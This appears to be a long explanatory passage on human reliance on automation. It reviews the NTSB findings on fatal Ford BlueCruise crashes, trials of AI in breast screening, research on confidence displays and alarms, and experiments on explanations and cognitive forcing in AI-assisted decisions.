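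Each handover also carries the risk that someone won't realise the task has come back to them. In a car, driver and automation can share the steering instead. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes research on systems that yield easily when the driver steers. These systems hold the lane less precisely, and drivers who can feel the imprecision stay more engaged. The benefit depends on drivers keeping their hands on the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise also let drivers steer along with it, but neither driver was doing so in the two fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated.

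### Limits on where and how fast

In those crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024, Ford cars using hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph while their drivers were not paying proper attention to the road. Three people died. The NTSB named overreliance in the probable cause of both crashes and also examined where and how fast Ford had allowed the system to run.

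Ford restricted hands-free driving to mapped motorways that met its criteria for lane width and curvature, and the car itself enforced the restriction. The NTSB approved of this because such a limit does not depend on the driver's compliance. But the hands-on mode worked on most roads with suitable lane markings. Roadworks make driving more complex, yet they alone did not switch off either mode unless they closed a lane or narrowed it too much.

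The limits on speed were much looser. BlueCruise worked at up to 80 mph hands-free and 113 mph with hands on the wheel. Above 65 mph, however, the cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the car's sensors had never registered as moving. Ford chose this to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges that the sensors might misidentify as stopped cars. The owner's manual did not mention this limitation. Between 65 and 80 mph, a driver could therefore take both hands off the wheel while the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles, leaving only emergency braking and the driver's own attention to prevent a collision.

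The car also had a speed-assistance function that could follow the posted limit, but drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise. Those who did could set it to cruise up to 20 mph above the limit. In Philadelphia the car was travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone, more than 20 mph over the limit, so the NTSB inferred that the function was off. Requiring the function would have helped only partly, because the driver could still have set it to 65 mph.

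The NTSB listed the 20 mph margin, the optional speed assistance and hands-free use in work zones with reduced limits among the deficiencies in Ford's design. It recommended that Ford choose speed margins that account for the system's capabilities, the traffic and the road. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines for manufacturers on setting maximum speeds according to what the whole system can do. Without waiting for the guidelines, manufacturers could cap hands-free speed at the highest speed at which their own tests show that the car reliably stops for a stationary vehicle in the dark.

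Loose safeguards were common in the industry. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, rated 14 partial automation systems from nine carmakers, including Ford, on their safeguards against misuse and inattention. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (IIHS, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

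### Emergency braking as a backup

A backup protects people from an automation failure only if it works when the automation does not. Suppose cruise control fails to slow for one stopped car in 100, and emergency braking misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, they both miss the same car one time in 1,000. But if darkness and high speed make both more likely to fail, emergency braking may miss eight in ten of the cars that cruise control misses. They then both miss the same car eight times in 1,000, although neither system's overall failure rate has changed.

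Drivers could switch off emergency braking in the Fords and still use BlueCruise, although the setting returned to "on" the next time they started the car. The NTSB called this a deficiency and recommended that BlueCruise run only with emergency braking engaged. The change would be easy to make and would close an obvious gap, but it would not have prevented either crash, because emergency braking was on in both cars and did not apply the brakes.

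Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions. The car needed strong combined evidence from camera and radar to trigger braking, and both have trouble with stationary objects at night and at high speed. Partial automation relies on similar sensors, so emergency braking in these cars was a separate function but not a fully independent backup.

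The NTSB concluded that at a lower speed of 45 mph, the Philadelphia car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver earlier or to reduce the severity of the crash. In an example from the NTSB's report, a car travelling at 62 mph must start hard braking at least 146 feet before a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. A car travelling at 74 mph that starts braking at the same point hits it at about 39 mph. Braking too late to avoid a crash can still save lives, because in crash data that the NTSB cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 per cent at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph.

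A US standard will require emergency braking on most new cars from September 2029. In tests that include darkness, the cars must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph. They must at least begin to brake at up to about 90 mph, but the standard sets no minimum speed reduction above 62 mph. Ford allowed hands-on mode at up to 113 mph, a speed at which even this future standard will not require emergency braking.

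### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

The NTSB cites an IIHS finding that partial automation did not lower crash rates beyond what crash-avoidance features achieve. Looser limits might be acceptable if it had prevented many crashes. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), the study behind the finding, compared police-reported crashes per mile in 17 US states, on the motorways where drivers mostly use partial automation. It covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017.

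BMWs with partial automation had 11 per cent fewer lane-departure crashes than those with only lane-departure prevention, but the confidence interval ran from 32 per cent fewer to 17 per cent more. Nissans with partial automation did crash less often than those with only the relevant crash-avoidance feature. Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers seldom use the automation and much of it does not work.

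| Nissan Rogues with partial automation, compared with crash avoidance alone | Motorways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lane-departure crashes | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The advantage was larger on slow roads, where the automation could hardly have caused it. Better headlights may explain part of the advantage, since the difference in lane-departure crashes on motorways was greatest in the dark. Buyers of the optional system may also have driven differently. Without the comparison on slow roads, the Nissan data would have looked like good evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

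Emergency braking, by contrast, was associated with a 49 per cent lower rate of rear-end crashes on motorways, and a driver can have that protection without automating the steering.

The study does not show that partial automation is useless or harmful. Cicchino did not know how often drivers had switched it on, some crash counts were small, and the systems were early designs that required hands on the wheel. Insurance claims also showed no significant further reduction from partial automation, but the IIHS explains that they include so many minor low-speed collisions that they could hide a benefit on motorways. Neither source provides good evidence that partial automation makes up for the inattention it allows. A company choosing cars for its drivers should therefore insist on emergency braking and treat partial automation as a convenience.

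### Letting automation decide how much people check

In healthcare, automation can direct human attention to the cases that need it most. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Whether radiologists should see these marks before forming a judgement is a separate design question.

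Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI support. If that figure counts readings, roughly seven in eight examinations had a single reader. The obvious danger is that the AI gives a low score to an examination that shows a cancer, which then doesn't get the second reading that might have found it.

Such misses should appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), are reassuring.

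| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that interval cancers were at most 20 per cent more frequent with AI than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met that aim. Among almost 106,000 women, there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Chance could explain this difference, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although Lund University announced fewer missed cancers.

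The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial has not yet shown how many lives the earlier detection saves.

MASAI is still much stronger evidence than a laboratory test with planted errors, because it measured outcomes for patients in routine screening. But it compared two complete ways of working and did not isolate the effect of reliance on automation. A screening programme could estimate how many cancers a lone reader misses by sending a random sample of low-score examinations to a second radiologist who does not know the score.

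## Showing the user how reliable the automation is

In the MASAI trial, the AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. A display can instead show such a score to the person who decides whether to check the AI's output. People who work with reliable automation see too few errors to judge when a check is worth the effort. If a display showed them how likely each output was to be wrong, they could check the doubtful ones and rely on the rest.

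Designers have tried four kinds of information, and each leaves something for the user to work out.

| Kind | Example | What the user still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated overall accuracy | "This aid is right in 90 per cent of cases" | Which cases make up the other 10 per cent |
| Confidence value for each case | "62 per cent" beside a diagnosis | Whether the number is sound, and what to do about it |
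| Graded alarm | An amber light for a possible fault, a siren for a probable one | How often each grade is false |
| Explanation of the output | A heat map over the part of an X-ray that most influenced the verdict | Whether that part is a good reason for the verdict |

### From the average to the case in hand

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and its user has time to check 200. A user who knows only that the aid is 90 per cent accurate has to choose which 200 to check at random, and will find about 20 errors if every check is perfect. Suppose instead that a display marks 200 recommendations as doubtful, and that 80 of the errors are among them. A user who checks those 200 equally well will find all 80, four times as many errors for the same number of checks, although the aid is no more accurate. The other 20 errors are among the 800 recommendations that the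 display did not mark, which the user has least reason to check.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) compared two ways of informing pilots about the reliability of a decision aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, using a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw continual updates of its confidence. Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

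This is good evidence for confidence displays, because the experiment measured what happened to the simulated aircraft as well as what pilots thought of the aid. Both groups had some information about reliability, so the advantage came from updating that information. But the pilots flew repeated approaches with the same aid, and were probably more aware of the confidence display than a crew who meet severe ice once in several years would be.

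### Whether the number is right

A confidence value has to match observed accuracy. About 90 per cent of the outputs that an aid labels 90 per cent certain should be right. A hospital can test this by grouping past outputs by label and counting the errors in each group. Testing high values takes the most data. To confirm a 99 per cent label to within half a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, the hospital needs about 1,500 outputs with that label.

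The confidence value that an aid shows has to match how often the aid is right, and it also has to differ between the cases the aid gets right and those it gets wrong. An aid that is right nine times in ten and shows "90 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the value doesn't help the user choose which cases to check.

A score on a screen may measure something other than the probability that the automation is right. The skin-lesion display that Ventura and colleagues tested had a melanoma score and a separate reliability score, which reflected how similar the image was to those used to train the model. In one of their examples, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was 11. Someone who saw only the melanoma score would have thought the verdict was nearly certain. The reliability score does not measure how often the model is wrong either, so its developers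 would have to compare it with outcomes before anyone could use it to decide what to check.

A displayed reliability value that was accurate last year may not be accurate now. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) review AI for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. They warn that models degrade as record-keeping, clinical practice and the mix of patients change, and that calibration can differ between groups of patients. Suppose outputs labelled 80 per cent reliable are correct for 90 per cent of younger patients and 70 per cent of older ones. If the two groups are equally large, a test on all patients together will give 80 per cent and hide the error in each group. A hospital should therefore test the values on its own patients, group by group, and repeat the test.

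### Whether anyone notices it

Even an accurate estimate of reliability still has to reach the user before the automation fails. Much of the research concerns conditional driving automation (SAE Level 3), which lets drivers do other things until the car asks them to take over. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulator study in which 34 people worked on a visual search task on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. Half of them had a display of the car's uncertainty, an animated heart whose rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog thickened. The screen also flashed red at each increase. After about 20 minutes, when the car was seven seconds from hitting a stopped vehicle, it asked the driver to take over.

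| After the request to take over | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 seconds | 1.64 seconds |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

Drivers with the display kept a significantly wider margin and swerved significantly less, but the difference in response time was not statistically significant. They were probably more aware of their surroundings, since they had looked at the road more as the fog thickened and had answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the experimenters froze the simulation. Drivers without the display could see the same fog through the windscreen but continued the search task at much the same pace.

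The display was never wrong, a large advantage that no real one will have. The heart rate it showed followed the fog, and the only failure came when the fog was thickest. A real car can also fail when its display shows high confidence. The limits of the cruise control in the two Fords that crashed did not depend on the weather, so an uncertainty display that tracked only visibility could have shown their drivers high confidence.

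Watching the display also took effort. In the 40 seconds before the request, drivers spent about 12 per cent of their time looking at it. They completed fewer searches even in clear weather and complained that they had to keep watching the heart for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep this up for long in a car that seldom fails.

Two earlier driving experiments also found safer takeovers, but opposite effects on trust. Helldin and colleagues (2013), as described by Kunze and colleagues, showed uncertainty as seven bars in the instrument cluster. Drivers who had the bars spent longer looking away from the road but took over faster than drivers who did not. They also trusted the car less. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a symbol of an uncertain face, which lengthened the time to collision when the automation failed,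 but their drivers trusted the car more. Judging these displays by whether they lowered trust would be misleading, because both left drivers better prepared.

A larger experiment found that a display alone can make monitoring worse. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, had 215 people in a high-fidelity simulator watch entertaining videos in their forward view. One group had only the video. A second group also had bars beside it that grew and turned from green to red as the car became less certain, and this group monitored the road less well than those without bars. For a third group, the words "check environment" replaced the picture whenever uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. After an interruption, people began to alternate between the video and the road, and they did so most in a fourth group, which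 had both the bars and the interruptions.

Bars may have failed here where a beating heart had worked because the heart's red flash drew people's eyes, and because a film is harder to leave than a search task set by an experimenter. Gerber and colleagues compared where people looked and how usable they found each design, so the experiment doesn't show how many collisions the interruptions would prevent. It does count against the simplest form of the remedy, which is to add an indicator to a screen and assume that people will look at it.

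### Whether it changes what people do

The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study could act on a low confidence value because they could undo their action and try another. If a nurse sees "60 per cent" beside a suggested dose and has no second source to consult or pharmacist to ring, she will either give the dose anyway or delay the treatment. The designer therefore has to decide what the user should do at each level of confidence, and the employer has to make that action possible.

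People may follow an automated system's wrong advice even when they are free to reject it. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which Romeo and Conti review, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals with an AI's help. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty or an explanation followed its wrong advice more often than those whom the software made think first. In a 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, 160 students managed uninhabited vehicle missions with an automated recommender that disclosed information about its reasoning. Feedback on how well their trust was calibrated did not help them recognise wrong recommendations. The result suggests that people can know they trust a system too much without knowing which of its outputs to reject, although professional operators may differ from students at a simulated console.

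Shipping companies are preparing for operators ashore to supervise ships that navigate themselves. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examined 100 studies of such ships and found that operators' unsafe actions cluster in handovers and emergencies, when there is least time to read a display. The review proposes software that estimates the operator's state and adjusts how much it explains, and when. This would add another automated judgement that could be wrong. A simpler precaution is to agree thresholds beforehand, for example that an operator takes the helm whenever confidence in the position of a nearby vessel falls below a set value.

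### Alarms and the arithmetic of rare faults

An alarm can show only two levels of confidence. Suppose 1 per cent of cases have a fault, and an alarm sounds in 95 per cent of those cases and in 5 per cent of the rest.

| In 10,000 cases | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 95 | 5 |
| No fault | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 |

The share of alarms that are real is

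(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.16, or 16 per cent.

False alarms outnumber real ones five to one, because healthy cases are 99 times as common as faulty ones. Someone who reads "95 per cent detection" on the box may wrongly expect most alarms to be real.

Operators quickly discover that most alarms are false. If they dismiss an alarm without looking, they are right 84 per cent of the time, and each false alarm they check means a walk to the bedside or the pump. If they come to answer only every second alarm, about 48 of the 100 faults get a response, although the alarm detected 95. A campaign against trusting machines too much would make this underreliance worse. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem in intensive care, where high rates of false positives erode trust and reduce the response to alarms.

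People may still rely too much on the alarm's silence. Only one silent case in about 1,900 contains a fault, so they have good reason to stop looking until the alarm sounds. They then miss the five faults that the alarm missed. In experiments cited by Romeo and Conti, Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that people had more trouble noticing a target that an AI had missed than noticing a false alarm. Detecting more faults would reduce this danger, but reducing false alarms alone would not.

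A designer can raise the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but the alarm will then miss more faults. Grading the alarm, for example into two levels if the same sensor data can support them, avoids some of those misses.

| Grade | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| Advisory | 15 | 445 | 3% |
| Both | 95 | 495 | 16% |

Grading helps because staff have reason to interrupt their work for an alarm that is real three times in five, and can review the advisories when they have time. It does not detect any additional faults. If nobody reviews the advisories, the system performs exactly like a single alarm with a higher threshold, and 15 more faults go unanswered. Grading therefore suits faults that develop slowly enough for a later review to help.

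Nguyen and colleagues recommend tiered notifications for sepsis alerts, careful thresholds, and suppressing alerts while staff are already resuscitating the patient. The clinical results they report come from programmes that changed the response as well as the alarm, so these results do not isolate the effect of the alarm or of tiering it. One programme, Sepsis Watch, can send the model's output to a rapid-response nurse, who reviews it and escalates the case if necessary. Hospitals that used this approach gave antibiotics sooner. Another programme, in five emergency departments, combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations, and compliance with a set of timed sepsis treatments rose from 68.4 to 78.3 per cent. An alert that goes to someone whose job is to deal with it meets the requirement that information should lead to a different action.

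### Whether explanations help

An explanation could in principle help people more than a confidence value, by letting them judge whether the AI's reasons are good enough to follow. If a heat map shows that an AI diagnosed pneumonia from the edge of the X-ray film, a doctor has a specific reason to reject the diagnosis.

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. In one of the 35 studies they reviewed, 92 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's output. Heat maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. The overall differences between the groups were not significant. In another study, 41 participants screened chemotherapy prescriptions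 with four types of explanation, and varying the format did not significantly improve their ability to detect wrong recommendations.

The review did not pool the results into an estimate of how much explanations help or harm. It also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations, and studies of trust calibration that did not address automation bias. The review gives good reason to doubt that explanations work in general, but these limits make it weak evidence that they never do.

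*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea directly with 457 American clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with help from an AI that the researchers had made systematically biased. Without help, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and biased advice explained with a heat map lowered it by 9.1. The difference between the two could be due to chance. The heat maps marked features irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias, but few clinicians seem to have used them that way. With an unbiased AI, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The results are consistent with a modest benefit from heat maps, but one far too small to offset the harm of the biased advice.

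Explaining a system's limits before people use it has also had little effect. Ventura and colleagues divided their participants into five groups. The first saw no example predictions beforehand, the second saw confident ones, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also learned that rotating or blurring a photograph, or changing its brightness, could greatly alter the AI's prediction even though the lesion was the same. The confidence of the examples did not affect how well people's ratings matched the AI's performance. Disclosing the limits affected the ratings of individual predictions on only some of the performance measures, and it had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole.

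In the same data, the set of lesions a participant saw accounted for about a third of the variation in calibration, and the introductory information for about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues infer that people respond more to the predictions they experience than to what they are told. That inference is weaker than these figures make it look, because they defined calibration as the distance between a person's rating and the AI's performance, and for most of their measures that performance differed from set to set. The sets would therefore have differed in calibration even if everybody had rated every verdict at 70 out of 100. The sets explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in the raw ratings.

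Defenders of explanations reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong kind. They argue that an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose work Romeo and Conti include, tested this with 731 people and a maze-solving task. They found that explanations reduced overreliance under certain conditions, and that people valued an easy explanation more when the task was hard. Under the rule for when a check is worth making, a good explanation lowers *c*, the time and effort the check takes, or raises *d*, the chance that the check reveals the error. A heat map usually does neither, because the doctor still has to read the whole image to find out whether the diagnosis is right.

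An explanation can be short and still be hard to check. "High risk because of age and blood pressure" is quick to read but gives a doctor no way to test whether the risk is high. This may explain the apparent conflict between the finding that easy explanations help and the finding by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) that the simplest explanations misled clinicians most when the AI was wrong. Long explanations can also cause problems. In a study of personnel selection with 1,403 participants, complex explanations added to the mental load and made the information harder to process.

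The most useful explanation may therefore be evidence that the user can compare with the output. Dikmen and Burns (2022) gave students assessing loans some specialist knowledge alongside an AI's predictions, and the students relied less on the wrong predictions. A pump could likewise show the usual range for a drug beside the rate it has calculated, so that the user can see a tenfold error at a glance. The range would not help a nurse notice a plausible dose for the wrong patient. For that, the nurse would need to see the patient's name and wristband number on the same screen.

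## Making people judge or check before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think for themselves before they can accept automated advice. Without such a step, a nurse can start a pump without reading the patient's name or wristband number, even when both are on the same screen as the dose. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, pause for a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis.

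A decision aid can force thought in five main ways.

| Measure | What the user does | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | Studies the case, records an answer, sees the advice, then keeps or changes the answer | Following wrong advice, and overlooking what the aid failed to mark |
| Advice on request | Works on the case and presses a button if they want the advice | Following wrong advice that they did not need |
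| Enforced delay | Looks at the case until the advice appears, for example after 30 seconds | Following wrong advice before forming any view |
| Confirmation of named evidence | Sees the advice, opens or enters a particular fact, such as the latest kidney result, then accepts or rejects the advice | Following advice that this fact contradicts |
| Partial explanation | Sees the advice with some of the reasoning and works out the rest | Accepting a finished argument without testing it |

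Having users record a judgement before they see the advice gives the best protection against omission errors, because they search the whole image before learning what the aid left unmarked. A delay or a request button gives them the same opportunity, but the software can't detect whether they took it. Asking users to confirm specific evidence works only against errors that the designer foresaw. For example, checking a kidney result can reveal an excessive dose but not an allergy.

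### The experiment with meals

The meal experiment that Romeo and Conti review tested the first three measures. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, recruited people online and showed them pictures of meals. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to ask for it, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer first.

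| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps prevented about a quarter of the commission errors and restored nearly half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three steps did not differ significantly. For the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, people followed the wrong suggestion 26 per cent of the time with a forcing step and 30 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

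Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw the suggestion at once, and about 67 per cent with a forcing step. That five-point loss may be due to chance, but it would explain why a 19-point gain on the meals where the AI was wrong barely changed overall accuracy. If both the gain and the loss are real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the aid is wrong more than about one time in five. It could still be worthwhile with a more accurate aid if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

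Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They trusted and liked them a little less, though neither difference was significant. People who gave their design higher ratings for trust and liking tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose between designs by a satisfaction survey might pick the one that protects patients least.

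Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised these people's score on the full decision from 2 to 11 per cent, while the others' rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not significant. But both groups got much better at picking the right ingredient, going from 8 to 29 per cent in the first group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the second. The groups therefore differed mainly on the full decision, which was harder and which nearly everyone got wrong.

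Partial explanations have done less well. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested them on 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. The partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but less than full explanations did. Hiding part of an explanation seems to have no advantage in tasks like these, where the full explanation makes the answer easy to check.

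### The order of reading in medical imaging

Radiologists have argued for years about whether they should make a judgement before seeing advice, though they use different terms. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls AI a concurrent reader if the radiologist sees its results while interpreting the images, and a second reader if the results appear only after the radiologist has read the scan.

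Concurrent reading is favoured mainly because it saves time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI assistance cut the average reading from 179 to 136 seconds and raised the share of aneurysms that readers found from 88 to 97 per cent. Requiring radiologists to complete an unaided reading first would lose most of the time saved. With the AI's help, inexperienced readers found every aneurysm, up from 69 per cent, but correctly cleared only 66 per cent of healthy patients, down from 81. This fall could be due to chance, but accepting the AI's false findings would also produce it.

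The extra time seems to improve accuracy a little. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of research on lung nodules, found two studies that compared using AI as a second reader with using it concurrently. Radiologists detected about two percentage points more of the nodules with AI as a second reader. The review still describes concurrent reading as much more feasible because radiologists have full schedules.

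In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tracked changes of mind as well as accuracy. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own answers, which they could then revise.

| | AI from the start | AI after an unaided reading |
|---|---|---|
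| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy over all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*For findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

Judging first made radiologists slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. These differences are small and uncertain, but the effect of the AI's flags is clearer. The software flagged a finding once the AI's confidence reached 60 per cent. Findings just either side of that threshold should be about equally likely to be real, yet radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20 per cent of those just below it and 48 per cent of those just above. For radiologists who judged first, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. The flags' greater influence on those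 who saw the AI from the start came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health, perhaps because radiologists took more care over the critical ones anyway.

Radiologists who had judged first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5 per cent of the answers that disagreed with the AI. In 47 of the revisions they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew a finding that it had not flagged. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. Their reluctance to change their answers may have done little harm here, since the AI's flags were right only about half the time on these deliberately difficult images, but it would do more harm with a more accurate system.

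Reading time averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups, which is surprising. But the study included few radiologists, and their individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so it could easily have missed a delay of 20 or 30 seconds.

The small Milan mammography study likewise found almost no difference between judging first and seeing the AI's results from the start. Judging first therefore seems to protect specialists less than it protected the online participants. Experts may still assess a case independently when they can already see the AI's results, so requiring them to judge first would help less.

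### Showing advice only when it disagrees

German breast screening has used AI software that withholds its rating of an examination until the radiologist has made a decision. In the few cases where the radiologist called an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women, 260,739 of whom had at least one radiologist who used the software.

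Alerts appeared in 2,233 examinations, fewer than one in 100. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women flagged in those alerts had cancer. These were about one in eight of the cancers found in the AI group, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests.

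The alerts also added little reading time overall. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with an alert and 30 seconds for those the AI left unclassified. Even if every alert added 70 seconds, the average examination would take only about 0.6 seconds longer.

This is the strongest evidence for putting judgement before advice in routine work, but the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some authors worked for its manufacturer. The study also compared the whole system with no AI, so it does not show that withholding the software's suspicion until the radiologist had made a judgement worked better than revealing it at once.

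The software still labelled more than half of all examinations "normal" in the work list before anyone read them. Among examinations that the AI considered normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group, where nobody saw the label. Chance or the radiologists' choice of cases could explain the gap, and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women than the control group did, so they did not simply accept the label. But the software will never raise an alert for a cancer it has labelled normal, so a designer who wants to prevent omission errors should withhold the reassuring label too.

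*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested the reverse order, in which AI reads first and a radiologist validates its marks. Four radiologists checked first readings by an AI or by a human colleague. The odds that they overturned a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, so they were not simply deferring to it. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first than when a colleague did, probably because the AI had raised more false alarms for them to correct.

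### Doctors with written cases

Doctors now also consult language models, which give a whole argument rather than a mark on an image. In the preprint *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a customised GPT-4's opinion before or after they answered. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases.

| | AI first | Own answer first |
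|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Neither difference was significant. However, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 per cent higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Six physicians in the group that answered first had not always followed the instructions. When their cases were excluded, answering first took significantly longer than seeing the AI first, by 92 seconds.

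Physicians who answered first did benefit from the AI. They averaged 75 per cent before seeing its opinion. Their answers on diagnosis and next steps then improved in 52 cases, got worse in 12 and kept the same score in 83. But the AI alone scored 87 per cent, so anything that kept physicians closer to their own first answers was likely to lower their scores. The trial included no planted errors, so it could not show how far answering first protects against wrong advice, but it does show that the measure can hold users back when the aid is better than they are.

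The trial also exposed a design fault that other hospitals could repeat. Physicians pasted their own answers into the model with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but judging by the transcripts, the physicians' answers appeared to influence its analysis. If an aid receives the user's answer, its agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that nobody can check such a prediction on the spot. Thinking longer about whether a patient will become violent may produce no new evidence, whereas people judging a meal can look at the plate again.

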